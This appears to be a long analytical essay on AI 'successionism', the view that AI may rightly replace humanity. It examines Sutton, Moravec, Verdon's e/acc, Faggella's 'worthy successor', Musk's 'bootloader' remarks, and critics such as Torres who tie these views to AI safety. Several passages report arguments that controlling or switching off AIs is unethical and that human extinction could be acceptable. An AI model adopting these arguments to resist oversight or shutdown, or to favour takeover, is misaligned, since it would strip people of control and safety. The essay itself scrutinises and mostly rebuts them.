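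How people see AIs won't determine how AIs behave, though. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that if people expected the next generation to be Nazis, kinship wouldn't make them comfortable handing over power. He worried that AIs might become very powerful very fast while people still didn't fully understand them, and calling AIs family doesn't address that worry.

A human child resembles its parents without anyone having to plan it. It inherits a body with the same needs, and normally a capacity for pain and affection. Its parents then spend years teaching it how to live with other people. The Futurist (1999) quotes Moravec as saying that intelligent machines will "share our goals and values". If they did, they would strongly resemble children. But a machine can be intelligent without sharing our goals and values, so someone has to make sure that it does. Alignment researchers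 are trying to do roughly that, and Moravec's comforting picture assumes that they succeed.

Sutton is less keen on passing on values. At the 2023 session he said it was arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and asked who would have the authority to define them. When Patel proposed giving AIs "prosocial values", as good parents do with children, Sutton asked whether there were any universal values everyone could agree on. Patel answered that parents don't settle what true morality is before they teach their children to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Sutton conceded that parents teach general principles, but said children will still come up with values their parents and grandparents find strange.

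Most parents can live with a child who has strange values, but they couldn't accept one who regards them as a waste of space. Parents can leave a lot to chance because the range of likely results is fairly narrow, and because a child who turns out badly is still one person among billions.

The second difference also affects Sutton's remark about off-switches. In the Wall Street Journal essay that Slashdot excerpts, he asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Hardly anyone would, partly because a child has experiences and a life to lose. Whether an AI does is an open question. If it does, switching it off for a minor fault would be monstrous, and Sutton is right to find the casual assumption of control disturbing. But humans are also subject to control. Parents restrain toddlers, courts imprison adults, and the police may shoot someone who is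 about to kill. An AI that tried to kill people would have no claim to more freedom than humans have.

A child's flourishing doesn't require its parents to die. Parents age and die whether or not they have children, and most hope to spend several decades with their children first. A child who killed them to inherit sooner would be a murderer, however gifted. A species doesn't wear out as a body does, because each generation replaces the last, so humanity never reaches an age at which it ought to make room. Moravec's advice to bow out "when we can no longer contribute" would be cruel in most families, where nobody thinks grandparents should do so once they stop being useful. The family comparison supports his pension scheme much better than it supports humanity's fading away afterward.

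### Sutton on human extinction

The Wall Street Journal's writer asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. Sutton began with his remark about human DNA, then said that most species eventually go extinct. He said humans are the most interesting part of the universe now but might not always be. He thought human extinction would be OK if "it was really true that we were holding the universe back" from being as good as it could be.

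Sutton's answer is conditional, and quotations that end with his remark about DNA make it sound more careless than it was. He didn't say that he wanted AIs to kill anyone. But the condition is strange, because it is hard to see how a few billion people on one planet could hold back a universe when machines that wanted more room could go almost anywhere else. Sutton also doesn't say who would decide whether the condition had been met, and AIs that wanted humans gone would be poor judges of it. His remark about other species doesn't justify human extinction, just as the fact that people have always died doesn't justify killing them. And those who object to extinction are mostly concerned about the people who would die, not the sanctity of DNA.

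Sutton gave Jacobin a different reason for calm. "Biological extinction, that's not the point," he said, because humanity's understanding, intelligence and consciousness "can go on without meat humans." This reason depends on conscious minds continuing, whereas in the Wall Street Journal he talked about being interesting. The two standards can conflict, since machines without any experiences might build an extremely interesting galaxy with no one in it to experience it. If consciousness is what counts, then the most important question about succession is whether AIs would be conscious, and Sutton's four steps don't address it.

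Sutton has also suggested that humans will be fine. In the interview about Oak Lab, one of the investors asked whether humans would become irrelevant if the company achieved everything it hoped for. "I don't think that's true at all," Sutton said, and he predicted that the world would become even more exciting for humans. He was presenting a new company to venture capitalists and had talked to them about investing that day, so he had a reason to be reassuring. But his answer matches what he said in the 2023 session, where he imagined AIs as something like citizens who would work peacefully alongside humans even when their goals differed.

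Sutton most likely hopes for coexistence and could accept human extinction under some conditions. That would make him a successionist, but not someone who is trying to cause extinction.

### His case against central control

Sutton bases his hope for coexistence on a political view. In his 2026 abstract, he argues that "the politics of AI parallels the politics of people", and that in both cases people should avoid centralised control based on fear and seek decentralised cooperation. Humans have different goals and mostly get along without anyone imposing shared goals on them, and he thinks AIs could join in on similar terms. At the 2023 session, he argued that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical and cautioned against keeping them in an inferior position, but he said that systems such as self-driving cars could remain tools.

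Sutton's view conflicts with that of many AI safety advocates, who want governments or developers to be able to halt dangerous projects, switch off dangerous systems and limit what those systems can pursue. He thinks such measures resemble the behavior of a fearful government. He has a point about the risk of such control, because anyone who could control every powerful AI would also have enormous power over people. And if some AIs turn out to have experiences that matter morally, keeping them in permanent servitude would be a serious wrong.

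Sutton's parallel with human politics has a weakness. People cooperate partly because they are roughly equal in strength and need one another. Even the most powerful person has to sleep and depends on others for food. But Sutton's own argument for succession predicts that AIs won't be our equals for long, because the most intelligent beings will gain most of the resources and power. If so, humans will soon have little to bargain with. Decentralised cooperation among people also relies on courts and police to restrain those who won't cooperate.

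At the 2023 session, Agüera y Arcas said that the historical record contains "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, and Sutton agreed. This may be right if "exterminating" means deliberately killing every member of a species. But humans have driven many animals to extinction by hunting them or taking over their habitats, usually without meaning to. In the Patel interview, Sutton himself mentioned the Neanderthals as a possible parallel for people today. They vanished after modern humans spread into their territory, though researchers still argue about why.

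In Moravec's account, retired humans are safe only while taxes, built-in laws and a ban on robot voting keep superior machines working for them. By Sutton's standards this control is slavery, even if engineers build the machines to enjoy serving. Without such control, humans would have to depend on the machines' goodwill, and Sutton is reluctant to let anyone decide in advance what the machines should value.

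## Effective accelerationism, "worthy successors" and how common the view is

Sutton draws his reasons for welcoming AI successors from the history of the universe, and the physicist Guillaume Verdon draws his from thermodynamics. Verdon worked on quantum computing at Google and later founded Extropic, which designs computer chips. In 2022, posting as "Beff Jezos", he helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants companies to develop AI as fast as possible. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Verdon ran the account.

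### Verdon's argument from thermodynamics

Verdon gave his reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a 2022 blog post he wrote with another pseudonymous author. It starts from a contested theory by the physicist Jeremy England that matter tends to organise itself into lifelike forms because those forms are good at dissipating energy. Physicists call energy that can still do work "free energy", and a process dissipates energy when it uses up this capacity. When a cup of coffee cools, for example, its heat spreads into the room and can no longer do much work. Living things dissipate energy constantly. A plant takes in concentrated sunlight, uses some of it to build leaves, and gives off heat.

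The second step is that greater intelligence gives access to more energy. A bacterium can use only the food it bumps into, but people can find oil under the seabed and split uranium atoms. A superintelligence might surround whole stars with solar panels. If the universe favours whatever dissipates energy best, then it favours intelligence, and the most intelligent civilisations most of all.

Verdon calls this tendency the "will of the universe" and concludes that people should help it along by expanding civilisation, making it more intelligent and increasing its energy use. Because the argument doesn't depend on biology, he and his co-author say that e/acc has no particular "allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it doesn't favour minds that run on biological material. They also expect that intelligence will need non-biological bodies to spread to the stars.

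### What the physics does and does not imply

Part of England's work is a mathematical result about things that copy themselves. Suppose that a replicator makes copies at a rate g, and that copies fall back into their raw ingredients at a rate δ. England showed in 2013 that

q/T + Δs ≥ k ln(g/δ)

Here q is the heat the replicator releases when it makes one copy, T is the temperature of the surroundings, Δs is the change in the replicator's own entropy (roughly, its disorder), and k is Boltzmann's constant. A replicator that multiplies much faster than its copies fall apart must generate a certain amount of entropy, usually by giving off heat.

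This is a minimum, and a replicator gains nothing merely by exceeding it. Because of the logarithm, the minimum rises slowly. If copies form a million times faster than they fall apart, the right-hand side is about 14k. If they form a billion times faster, it is only about 21k. England estimated that if the bacterium *E. coli* gave off half as much heat when it divided, it would be close to the limit. So one of the most successful organisms on Earth uses energy fairly efficiently, as one would expect where food is scarce.

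England's more ambitious idea is that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to drift into arrangements that absorb and dissipate a lot of it, because changes that dissipate energy are hard to undo. This may well happen in some systems, but physicists dispute how general it is. There is no accepted law that living things, let alone civilisations, evolve to dissipate as much energy as they can.

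Verdon's second step is also doubtful. Human civilisation uses about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, nearly all of which would end up as heat even if the planet had no life. Intelligence could eventually make a larger difference, since a civilisation that collected all of a star's light would dissipate energy that otherwise travels off into space. But intelligent beings can also decide to use less energy. They insulate their houses, and a civilisation might save its fuel for trillions of years.

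Even if both steps were right, they wouldn't show that people ought to do anything. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system doesn't decrease, whether or not people build superintelligence. A physical tendency also doesn't make its results good. Few people would see a reason to start a wildfire in the fact that it dissipates energy much faster than the forest it burns.

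Verdon could answer that he doesn't value heat for its own sake. In his post he describes civilisations that turn free energy into "utility" on ever larger scales, and a wildfire produces very little utility. This is a better view, but it requires him to give up the claim that physics supplies the goal, because someone has to decide what counts as utility, and for whom. If utility includes the wellbeing of people now alive, a future in which they are killed involves an enormous loss, however much energy their successors use.

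A more practical version of the argument is that civilisations that expand and secure energy will probably outlast those that don't, so anyone who wants a lasting civilisation should favour growth. This is reasonable, and physics supports part of it, since every future worth having will need free energy. But it is an argument for growth by beings one cares about, not a reason to hand the galaxy to machines because they grow faster.

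E/acc is open to successionism because it combines Verdon's lack of allegiance to biology with the advice to follow whichever process is winning, and nothing in that advice protects humans if they start to lose. Like Page's insult, Verdon's attitude doesn't by itself amount to a wish for AI to replace humans.

In the 2022 post, Verdon also dismisses the worry that the winners might have no experiences at all, arguing that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage to conscious ones. That may be true, but nobody knows, and chess programs beat every human player without, as far as anyone can tell, having any experiences.

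### Faggella's conditions for a worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur and podcaster, worries much more than effective accelerationists do about which AI takes over. He doesn't think speed or winning makes an AI a worthy successor, which he defines as an AI so capable and morally valuable that people should prefer that it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life.

He has two main conditions. The successor must be conscious, ideally with much richer experiences than humans have. It must also have what he calls autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making", by which he means that it can keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. An AI that met only one condition might sit in permanent bliss and never do anything else, or be endlessly inventive and feel nothing.

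Faggella's second condition depends on an idea he calls "potentia". In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), a writer on AI who says he used to hold this kind of view, takes it to mean roughly "the spark of life". Faggella, who borrows the word from the philosopher Spinoza, is a bit more definite. He applies it to all the powers by which living things persist, from a shell or a sense of smell to language and science. Evolution has been adding to these powers for billions of years, and he wants this to continue after humans.

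This is why he thinks human values are a small part of what is possible. A sea snail has no notion of music, friendship or mathematics, and none of these would exist if sea snails had fixed the goals of all later life. Faggella sees no reason to think the list of good things was complete when humans arrived. He told the Wall Street Journal that the permanent centre of all moral value "will not be f*cking opposable thumbs", as Landymore reports.

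He is probably right that there are good things humans can't imagine. But if humans are to a superintelligence as snails are to humans, as his comparison suggests, they are badly placed to judge whether it is worthy. If an AI told its makers that it had discovered values far beyond their understanding, they couldn't tell whether it had or whether it had only learned to say impressive things. Consciousness is also hard to check, because researchers have no agreed test for it, and a chatbot trained on millions of descriptions of feelings can produce another one whether or not it feels anything.

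Nor would new values require losing the old ones: humans developed music without killing off the sea snails.

Shapiro objects instead that Faggella's conclusion follows only if humanity is inferior, unworthy of preservation and beyond redemption, and he sees misanthropy behind it. That is a little unfair, because Faggella can think humans are wonderful and still welcome something else that could be much better. But Shapiro is right that "superior" doesn't imply "must take over the cosmos". He also imagines people using superintelligence to become healthier and more capable while staying recognisably human, and someone who wants life's powers to grow has no obvious reason to rule that out.

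Shapiro is less convincing when he says that nobody will fund a replacement for humanity because there is no money in it. Investors have put many billions of dollars into companies that openly aim to build superintelligence. They presumably expect to survive and profit, but their expectations won't determine what the technology does.

Faggella thinks most possible AIs would be unworthy, so he has reason to dislike a race to build AI. He has called for international coordination so that companies and governments don't rush out whichever system they can finish first. On this point he is closer to people who want to slow AI down than to Verdon, though he wants the extra time for a different purpose.

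### The symposiums

Faggella has also held events on the idea. Wired reported on one in San Francisco in June 2025, where about a hundred guests met in a mansion to discuss what should come after humanity. He told the magazine that people at the big laboratories who expect advanced AI to end humanity don't talk about it because their incentives don't permit it.

Another symposium took place in New York in September 2025. Samuel described it in Vox the following May and reported remarks by an unnamed researcher at an AI laboratory. Anonymity may allow people to be more honest, especially if their employers would dislike what they say, but it also prevents readers from finding out whether the speaker trains the most powerful models or works on something unrelated. People who spend a day discussing worthy successors are also far more likely than their colleagues to find the idea attractive.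 These gatherings are good evidence that the view has some support inside AI companies, but not of how common it is there.

### Musk's "biological bootloader"

Elon Musk has used the same metaphor for twelve years, but his tone has changed. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes his tweet from August 2014: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was unfortunately looking more and more likely. In April 2025 he wrote that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader", without the "hope" or the "unfortunately". In a post on 5 October 2026, he presented that role as a possible success.

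He was replying to a post that said he had been "calling it SI in 2014" (SI is short for superintelligence), so he may well have had his old tweet in mind. In IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), Nica Marie Virtudazo described his new post as a reframing of his earlier warning and said he was still drawing attention to the risks of AI.

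Others were much less relaxed. Gary Marcus announced that Musk was ready to replace humans. He argued that "bootloaders exist to be replaced", and that even if Musk didn't want AI to kill everyone, he was at least conceding that humanity would be replaced. According to Torres, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that Musk had torn off his mask and that his "endgame is finally clear". Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, said Musk had claimed that people were building "a successor species". He also pointed out that Musk had recently suggested that AI models have moral patienthood, meaning that how people treat them matters for their own sake. Musk has sued OpenAI, and "successor species" was Ball's phrase, but his interpretation of Musk isn't an odd one.

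Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, also thought Musk was calling this a good fate for humanity. Zhou, whose daughter was about to be born, had the same reaction to several visions of the future, including Musk's post: "I don't want this."

Marcus's point about bootloaders isn't quite right technically. As Arena Magazine writer Ginevra Davis notes, a bootloader isn't necessarily deleted once its work is done. Computers generally keep it because they need it the next time they start up. The metaphor therefore fits a future in which humans are idle at least as well as one in which they are dead, though many people would object to being idle too.

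Musk has since discussed the subject twice at length. On 20 October he spoke to his biographer, Walter Isaacson, on a podcast. In the edited Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he says humans can't expect to stay in charge of machines vastly more intelligent than they are. He expects such machines to treat people somewhat as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule them. He also says AI might still wipe humanity out, and he hopes to reduce that risk by making AI curious and truthful, so that it finds human civilisation worth preserving.

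Musk came closer to answering his critics on 1 December, in an interview for Tablet magazine's podcast *God Coded*. The host, Liel Leibovitz, asked whether it would be a tragedy or simply a law of nature if humans were only a bootloader. The question was about the idea in general, not the October post. According to another edited translation, also titled *马斯克最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026), Musk answered that digital intelligence would exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but that this was no reason for humans to leave the stage. He said that nobody yet knows how robust digital minds are, whereas humans have shown that they can survive on Earth, so humans should stay on as a backstop. Radar Digital's English report of the interview, *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god*, likewise describes him defending humanity as a possible safeguard against the weaknesses of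 digital systems.

This is a rather weak reason to keep humans around. It would no longer apply once digital minds had proved reliable or built a better backstop. Musk's argument for founding xAI was similar. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, reports that he thought a smarter AI would be less likely to wipe out humanity, and hoped people could keep a superintelligence amused. In both cases, human survival depends on AIs continuing to find people useful or interesting. Sutton's standard of being interesting has the same weakness.

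But Musk also gave Leibovitz reasons that don't depend on usefulness, and they are hard to read as a plea for extinction. He said he would most like the future in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, in which superintelligent AIs look after people and help them flourish. He liked a proposal from an old AI safety conference that AI should maximise everyone's freedom of action. He told people who think the Earth would be better off without humans to start with themselves and leave everybody else alone.

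Musk still tells the story of his quarrel with Larry Page and still says he is on humanity's side. Even before xAI, he didn't think people could stay as they were. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports him saying that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI. His attitude to humans losing the lead has changed most. In 2014 he regretted the prospect, and by October 2026 he was describing a version of it as success. In the *Culture* novels, people live long and pleasant lives while AIs make the important decisions, which is a form of handover. Musk seems willing to accept something like that, but he wants humans to survive.

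*The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* (Torres, 2026) reports that an xAI employee named Michael Druggan wrote that people should build a worthy successor and "accept that fate" if it killed everyone to turn their atoms into data centres. Musk quickly fired him. Torres thinks that Musk now "seems to share the very same view", but Musk shares part of it at most. Druggan was prepared to accept the death of everyone on Earth, whereas Musk had said, two days before Torres published that comparison, that humans shouldn't make way for machines. Someone could fairly say that Musk's plans make extinction more likely than he admits, but that would criticise his judgment about risk, not his goals.

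### How many people hold the view

Most claims about the popularity of successionism come from people's impressions of their own acquaintances. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, told the Wall Street Journal that some AI researchers regard favouring people over AI as a "reprehensible mind virus". He thought few people held this belief, but that they were "positioned in stations of great influence". Shapiro also describes a small but growing group, but Torres calls the replacement view "pervasive within Silicon Valley".

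Torres and Lanier are partly counting different things. Torres includes people who want to upload their minds or merge with machines, and gives Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as examples. Lanier was talking about people who want humanity to make way for AI. Someone who hopes to live for a thousand years as an upload would fit Torres's category but might be horrified by the view Lanier described.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, recalled that more than 5% of the AI professionals he had talked to about extinction risk argued that human extinction from AI would be morally okay, and that roughly another 5% argued that it would be good.

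But the estimate comes from memory and covers only people who discussed extinction with one particular researcher. They may have been unusually interested in philosophy, and some may have been defending a position for the sake of argument. The estimate could also be too low, because people who hold an unpopular view often keep it to themselves, as Faggella says they do in the big laboratories. The true figure could easily be 2% or 15%.

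People also drop the context of numbers like this when they repeat them. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, refers to "the 5-10% of people in AI development" who would accept being supplanted, but gives no source. The figure may come from Critch's estimate. If so, the commenter is applying to the whole industry a number that Critch based on his memory of his own conversations.

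Surveys with proper samples have mostly not asked whether people would welcome AI successors. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example. This forecast doesn't show which respondents would object to extinction. Because the question presented extinction as an extremely bad outcome, a successionist had no natural way to disagree.

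Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States for a 2019 paper on the psychology of existential risk, and found that people think human extinction needs to be prevented. The study was about catastrophes in general, so it doesn't show how people would feel if humanity dwindled peacefully over several centuries while conscious AIs carried on its culture. Torres writes that approximately all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by superintelligence or other digital beings. Most of them very likely do, but the claim that approximately all do is a guess.

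A good survey would ask a random sample of people who build advanced AI about separate cases: AI kills everyone, people gradually stop having children, everybody chooses to become digital, and humans live on without power. Many people would answer these differently, and a single question about whether AI should "succeed" humanity wouldn't distinguish between them.

Counting e/acc supporters wouldn't be a good way to measure how common the view is. Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" after his name on X, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed Verdon's pseudonym among the patron saints of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in 2023. Tan's label shows that he wanted to be seen as favouring faster technological progress, but not whether he wants humans to go on existing.

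Andreessen isn't proposing AI as humanity's heir. In his manifesto, he describes intelligent machines as making humans more capable and writes, "All the machines work for us." In an essay the same year, he argued that AI has no desires and won't come alive any more than a toaster will. But he and Verdon both want developers to face fewer restraints, so if superintelligence is dangerous, Andreessen could help bring about a succession that he doesn't want or believe in.

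## How critics connect successionists to AI safety

Andreessen could help bring about a succession he doesn't want, and critics make a similar claim about AI safety advocates. They say the advocates talk about protecting humanity but are working towards a future in which it has no lasting place.

Émile P. Torres has argued this in the most detail, partly from experience. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) describes being an active member of the movement from 2009 to 2019 and cites a 2023 survey that ranks Torres sixth among contributors to research on existential risk. So Torres is well placed to know what leading members believed in those years. This experience is a weaker guide to AI safety today, because the field has grown so much that most people in it probably joined after Torres left.

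### The argument in six steps

Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper is mainly about why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Gebru and Torres trace this ambition to eugenics and urge researchers to work on defined tasks instead, because researchers can develop safety protocols for those.

*A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, Globaia's summary of the paper, reports its argument that the people behind the race tell two stories about AGI, one in which it brings paradise and one in which it brings doom. On this view, both stories help to justify building it, since paradise is the prize and the danger is a reason to trust only the "right" people with the work. Globaia adds that the argument is about those who set the goals and pay for the research, and that many AI researchers have never come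 across these ideologies.

This groups successionists with safety advocates, but it leaves open whether humans would survive if the group achieved its goals. Torres (2025) takes up that question in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, describing two ways to eliminate biological people: copying human minds into computers and building separate AIs to take over. Both could also happen together. Torres cites Faggella's San Francisco symposium as evidence that many people in Silicon Valley now like the idea of AI successors, along with Jaron Lanier's statement that he meets many AI workers who think it would be good to wipe people out.

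In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) extends the charge to AI safety, calling the field's ultimate aims, as its founders conceived them, "broadly pro-extinctionist".

Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as a physicist, reaches a related conclusion by a different argument in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). *The penalty of Adams*, a hostile review (Ćirković 2026), quotes him attacking "the leaders of Silicon Valley and their kept futurists" and insisting that humanity's greatest problems are social, so technology can't heal the world. On this view, successionists and safety researchers are connected because both expect technology to decide humanity's fate. That is much easier to show than a shared wish for humans to disappear, but it proves less, because two people can both put their faith in technology and disagree completely about whether humans should survive.

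None of these authors lists the steps in order, but their texts together yield something like this:

1. Influential technologists say that AI or other posthumans should take humanity's place, or that it would be fine if they did.
2. They say so because they hold a wider worldview, TESCREAL, whose aim is a civilisation of posthumans spread across the universe.
3. AI safety grew out of this worldview and took its goals from it.
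4. So what AI safety advocates ultimately want from "aligned" superintelligence is a posthuman civilisation.
5. Biological humans wouldn't last long in such a civilisation.
6. So if AI safety succeeded, humanity would disappear, much as it would if the successionists had their way.

Step 1 adds little to the argument. The other steps would be just as strong or weak if Sutton and Faggella changed their minds. Quotations from successionists make the conclusion easier to believe because they show that some intelligent and influential people hold such views. But they are evidence about AI safety only if the speaker works in AI safety, or if something else shows that people in AI safety agree.

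Torres's main argument for step 4 is about definitions. Torres takes "existential risk", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002, to mean any event that would prevent a universe-wide posthuman utopia. Alignment researchers want to prevent superintelligence from causing an existential catastrophe, so Torres concludes that an "aligned" superintelligence is, by definition, one that brings the utopia about.

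That doesn't follow, because an AI that doesn't ruin the future could still lead to many different futures. Bostrom's definition also covers two kinds of disaster: the annihilation of intelligent life that originated on Earth, and the permanent loss of most of its potential. Someone can spend a career trying to prevent the annihilation without having a view on what that potential is.

Torres has a better argument, though. If missing out on the utopia is an existential catastrophe, then so is deciding never to build the technology that leads to it. People who only wanted to protect those now alive would have no reason to consider that decision a catastrophe. Torres contrasts Bostrom with the computer scientist Bill Joy, who argued in 2000 for giving up whole fields of dangerous technology. So one way to find out what safety advocates want is to ask how they would feel if nobody ever built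 superintelligence.

In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, Scott Alexander argued that a permanent ban would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres takes him to be a pro-extinctionist, not just someone who would accept human disempowerment, but the sentence doesn't establish that. Alexander clearly believes that a permanent ban would be an enormous loss for humanity. But the "early grave" is a worry about humans dying, and people in a permanent childhood could want to grow up without wanting anyone to replace them.

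### What counts as human extinction

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, a paper in a bioethics journal, Torres (2025) distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, much as dying differs from being dead. Pro-extinctionists favour being extinct, but nearly all of them agree with everyone else that going extinct would be bad if it made people suffer or die early against their will. The philosopher David Benatar, for instance, would accept extinction only if people chose to stop having children.

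When Torres calls someone a pro-extinctionist, it doesn't mean the person wants to kill anybody. A reader could easily misread the word in a newsletter about AI, particularly one that also discusses machines that might kill everyone.

The paper also explains how a promise to prevent "human extinction" might cover less than it seems to. On Torres's minimal definition, human extinction has happened if humanity existed at one time and doesn't exist at a later time. Whether it has happened therefore depends on what "humanity" means. Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life". If a superintelligence killed every person on the planet and carried on by itself, it would still be intelligent life from Earth, so by Bostrom's definition humanity would not be extinct. Greaves and MacAskill's broad use of "human" could give the same result.

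This is some of the critics' best evidence, because it comes from published definitions and doesn't require guesses about anyone's motives. Torres grants that people who use these definitions might still call such an event a horrible catastrophe. A definition in a philosophy paper shows how the writers use a word there, not everything they care about.

Public warnings about AI don't usually rely on the broad definition either. In a 2023 article for Time, which Torres quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under present conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". His warning would still apply if the AI counted as humanity, because it is about the deaths of people alive now.

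### Why Torres thinks "successionism" is too narrow a word

In October 2026, Torres objected to the word "successionist" because it leaves out people who want transformed humans, not unrelated machines, to take over. Torres regards the quarrel between these people and the successionists as a dispute among pro-extinctionists over which kind of pro-extinctionism is best, and expects it to become more public.

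Counting people who hope to become posthuman as successionists makes the critics' argument much stronger. An AI safety advocate can answer the charge of successionism by saying that the purpose of their work is to prevent an AI takeover. That doesn't answer Torres's version, which is about what the advocate hopes will happen after a takeover is averted.

Torres breaks the project into two steps. People first create a posthuman species or become one, and that species then replaces humanity. Holders of the coexistence view want the first step but oppose the second, a combination Torres considers "totally implausible". Torres argues that in a world run by posthumans, ordinary humans would have no scientific, economic or political role, but would still use space, energy and materials that posthumans thought they could put to better use. Torres therefore doubts that humans would survive for more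 than a brief moment.

How convincing Torres's prediction is depends on what posthumans care about. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave the whole planet to ordinary humans and lose almost no energy. But a being that cared only about maximising total happiness would think even that loss wrong, because it could use the same sunlight to run far more than eight billion happy digital minds. The prediction is quite plausible for beings like that.

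It is much less plausible for beings that keep promises, respect other people's property or love their grandparents. People today look after relatives with severe dementia without asking what the relatives contribute, and they set aside land for animals that do nothing for the economy. But settlers have often taken land from weaker peoples and told themselves that they would make better use of it. Goodwill has done a poor job of protecting people who lacked power, so those who hold the coexistence view should be able to say what would protect ordinary humans once nobody needed them.

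Uploading further narrows the gap between transformation and replacement. In the 2025 article on digital eugenics, Torres argues that a copy of someone's mind wouldn't be that person, because a computer could run two copies at once, and deleting one would leave the same person both alive and dead. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci has called uploading a technologically sophisticated form of suicide. If they are right, people who volunteer for uploading in the hope of surviving as software would die and leave a replacement behind. Other philosophers disagree. Derek Parfit, for example, argued that what matters in survival is the continuity of memories and character, which could matter just as much without strict identity.

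Torres's own ethical views complicate the accusation. In the bioethics paper, Torres holds, with some qualifications, that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved. If everyone freely decided not to have children, Torres would see nothing bad in humanity ending. Most longtermists would be appalled, because they think the loss of all future generations would be far worse than even the deaths of everyone alive. In that case, the people Torres accuses of pro-extinctionism would be trying to prevent an extinction that Torres would accept.

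This suggests that Torres and longtermists disagree less about whether humanity should disappear than about what would be lost if it did. Torres worries about the people who would suffer and die. Longtermists worry about those people and also about an empty future, and some would be satisfied if posthumans filled it.

It also means Torres can't object to a posthuman future just because it would contain no humans. If people changed gradually, by choice and without anyone dying early, then on Torres's view nothing would be bad about the extinction itself. The objection must be that the change wouldn't happen that way. Torres does think almost nobody wants digital beings to take over. If so, a small group would be imposing its plans on everyone else. The critics' case would probably be clearer if it centred on consent rather than extinction.

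### Thiel, Ord and Amodei as evidence

Torres cites an exchange from June 2025, in which the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, said he didn't know, and said the question contained many others. Douthat then asked him directly whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said yes.

Thiel's hesitation is easier to understand in context, though it looks damning by itself. Douthat had just said that some people in AI hope to create a successor species or to merge minds with machines. Thiel went on to say that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Later he rejected uploading, saying "I'd rather have my body." Because he wants humans to become immortal and radically different, he has a good reason to pause over the word "endure": he may not know whether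 the result would count as the human race.

So the exchange is evidence that Thiel is a transhumanist but, as Torres acknowledges, not that he wants AI heirs. But Torres also concludes that transhumanists like Thiel apparently want to create a new species "to take over and rule the world". Nothing in the quoted remarks supports that. Thiel spoke about people being *able* to change, which is compatible with other people staying as they are.

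His hesitation is even weaker evidence about AI safety. Although he was an early donor to Yudkowsky's research institute, he attacked safety advocates in the same interview, warning that fear of existential risk could lead people to accept a totalitarian world government.

Toby Ord's case is different because he belongs to the group the critics are talking about. Ord, an Oxford philosopher and longtermist, argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that protecting humanity from existential risks should be a global priority. In a May 2026 Vox article, Sigal Samuel quotes him while describing what unites successionists.

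Quoting Ord can show at most that successionists share some of his beliefs, such as that the future could be immensely long and much better than the present. It can't show that he is a successionist, but readers who don't know his work might easily think he is, since most people would assume that someone quoted in a description of a group belongs to it.

Ord's view is a good reason not to infer successionism from hopes for a vast future. He has those hopes, and he concludes that people should take much more care to keep humanity alive. According to Torres, Ord sees about a one in ten chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and he thinks extinction might remove the only beings in the universe who can act on right and wrong.

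However, Ord gives some support to Torres's wider charge when he writes in *The Precipice* that reaching humanity's full potential would probably involve becoming something beyond the humanity of today. He is hoping for transformation, and whether that would lead to replacement depends on whether people would be free to decline it.

Torres's treatment of Dario Amodei is less careful. In the passage about uploads that Torres quoted in October 2026, Amodei also wrote that there is "a chance" that people will become able to radically modify human biology. Torres added that the risks Amodei mentions are ones to be overcome, because transcendence is the ultimate goal. Amodei doesn't say that in the passage. Four weeks later, Torres told journalists that, according to Amodei's writing, superintelligence *will* make such modifications and even uploading possible within three to eight years. Amodei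 evidently takes these possibilities seriously, but he is much more tentative in the quoted passage, and he doesn't say there that he wants ordinary humans to disappear. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say so in public, and bases the charge on what would happen to humans if posthumans ruled.

### Label, history, premises and consequences

The critics move between several kinds of connection, and each needs different evidence.

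The weakest connection is a **shared label**. The term "TESCREAL" can cover both an effective altruist who donates money for malaria nets and an engineer who hopes to live forever as software. One person's statements about AI successors are evidence of the other's views only if people under the label mostly agree on the subject. To show that, critics would need a survey, or at least a collection of statements that weren't selected for being shocking.

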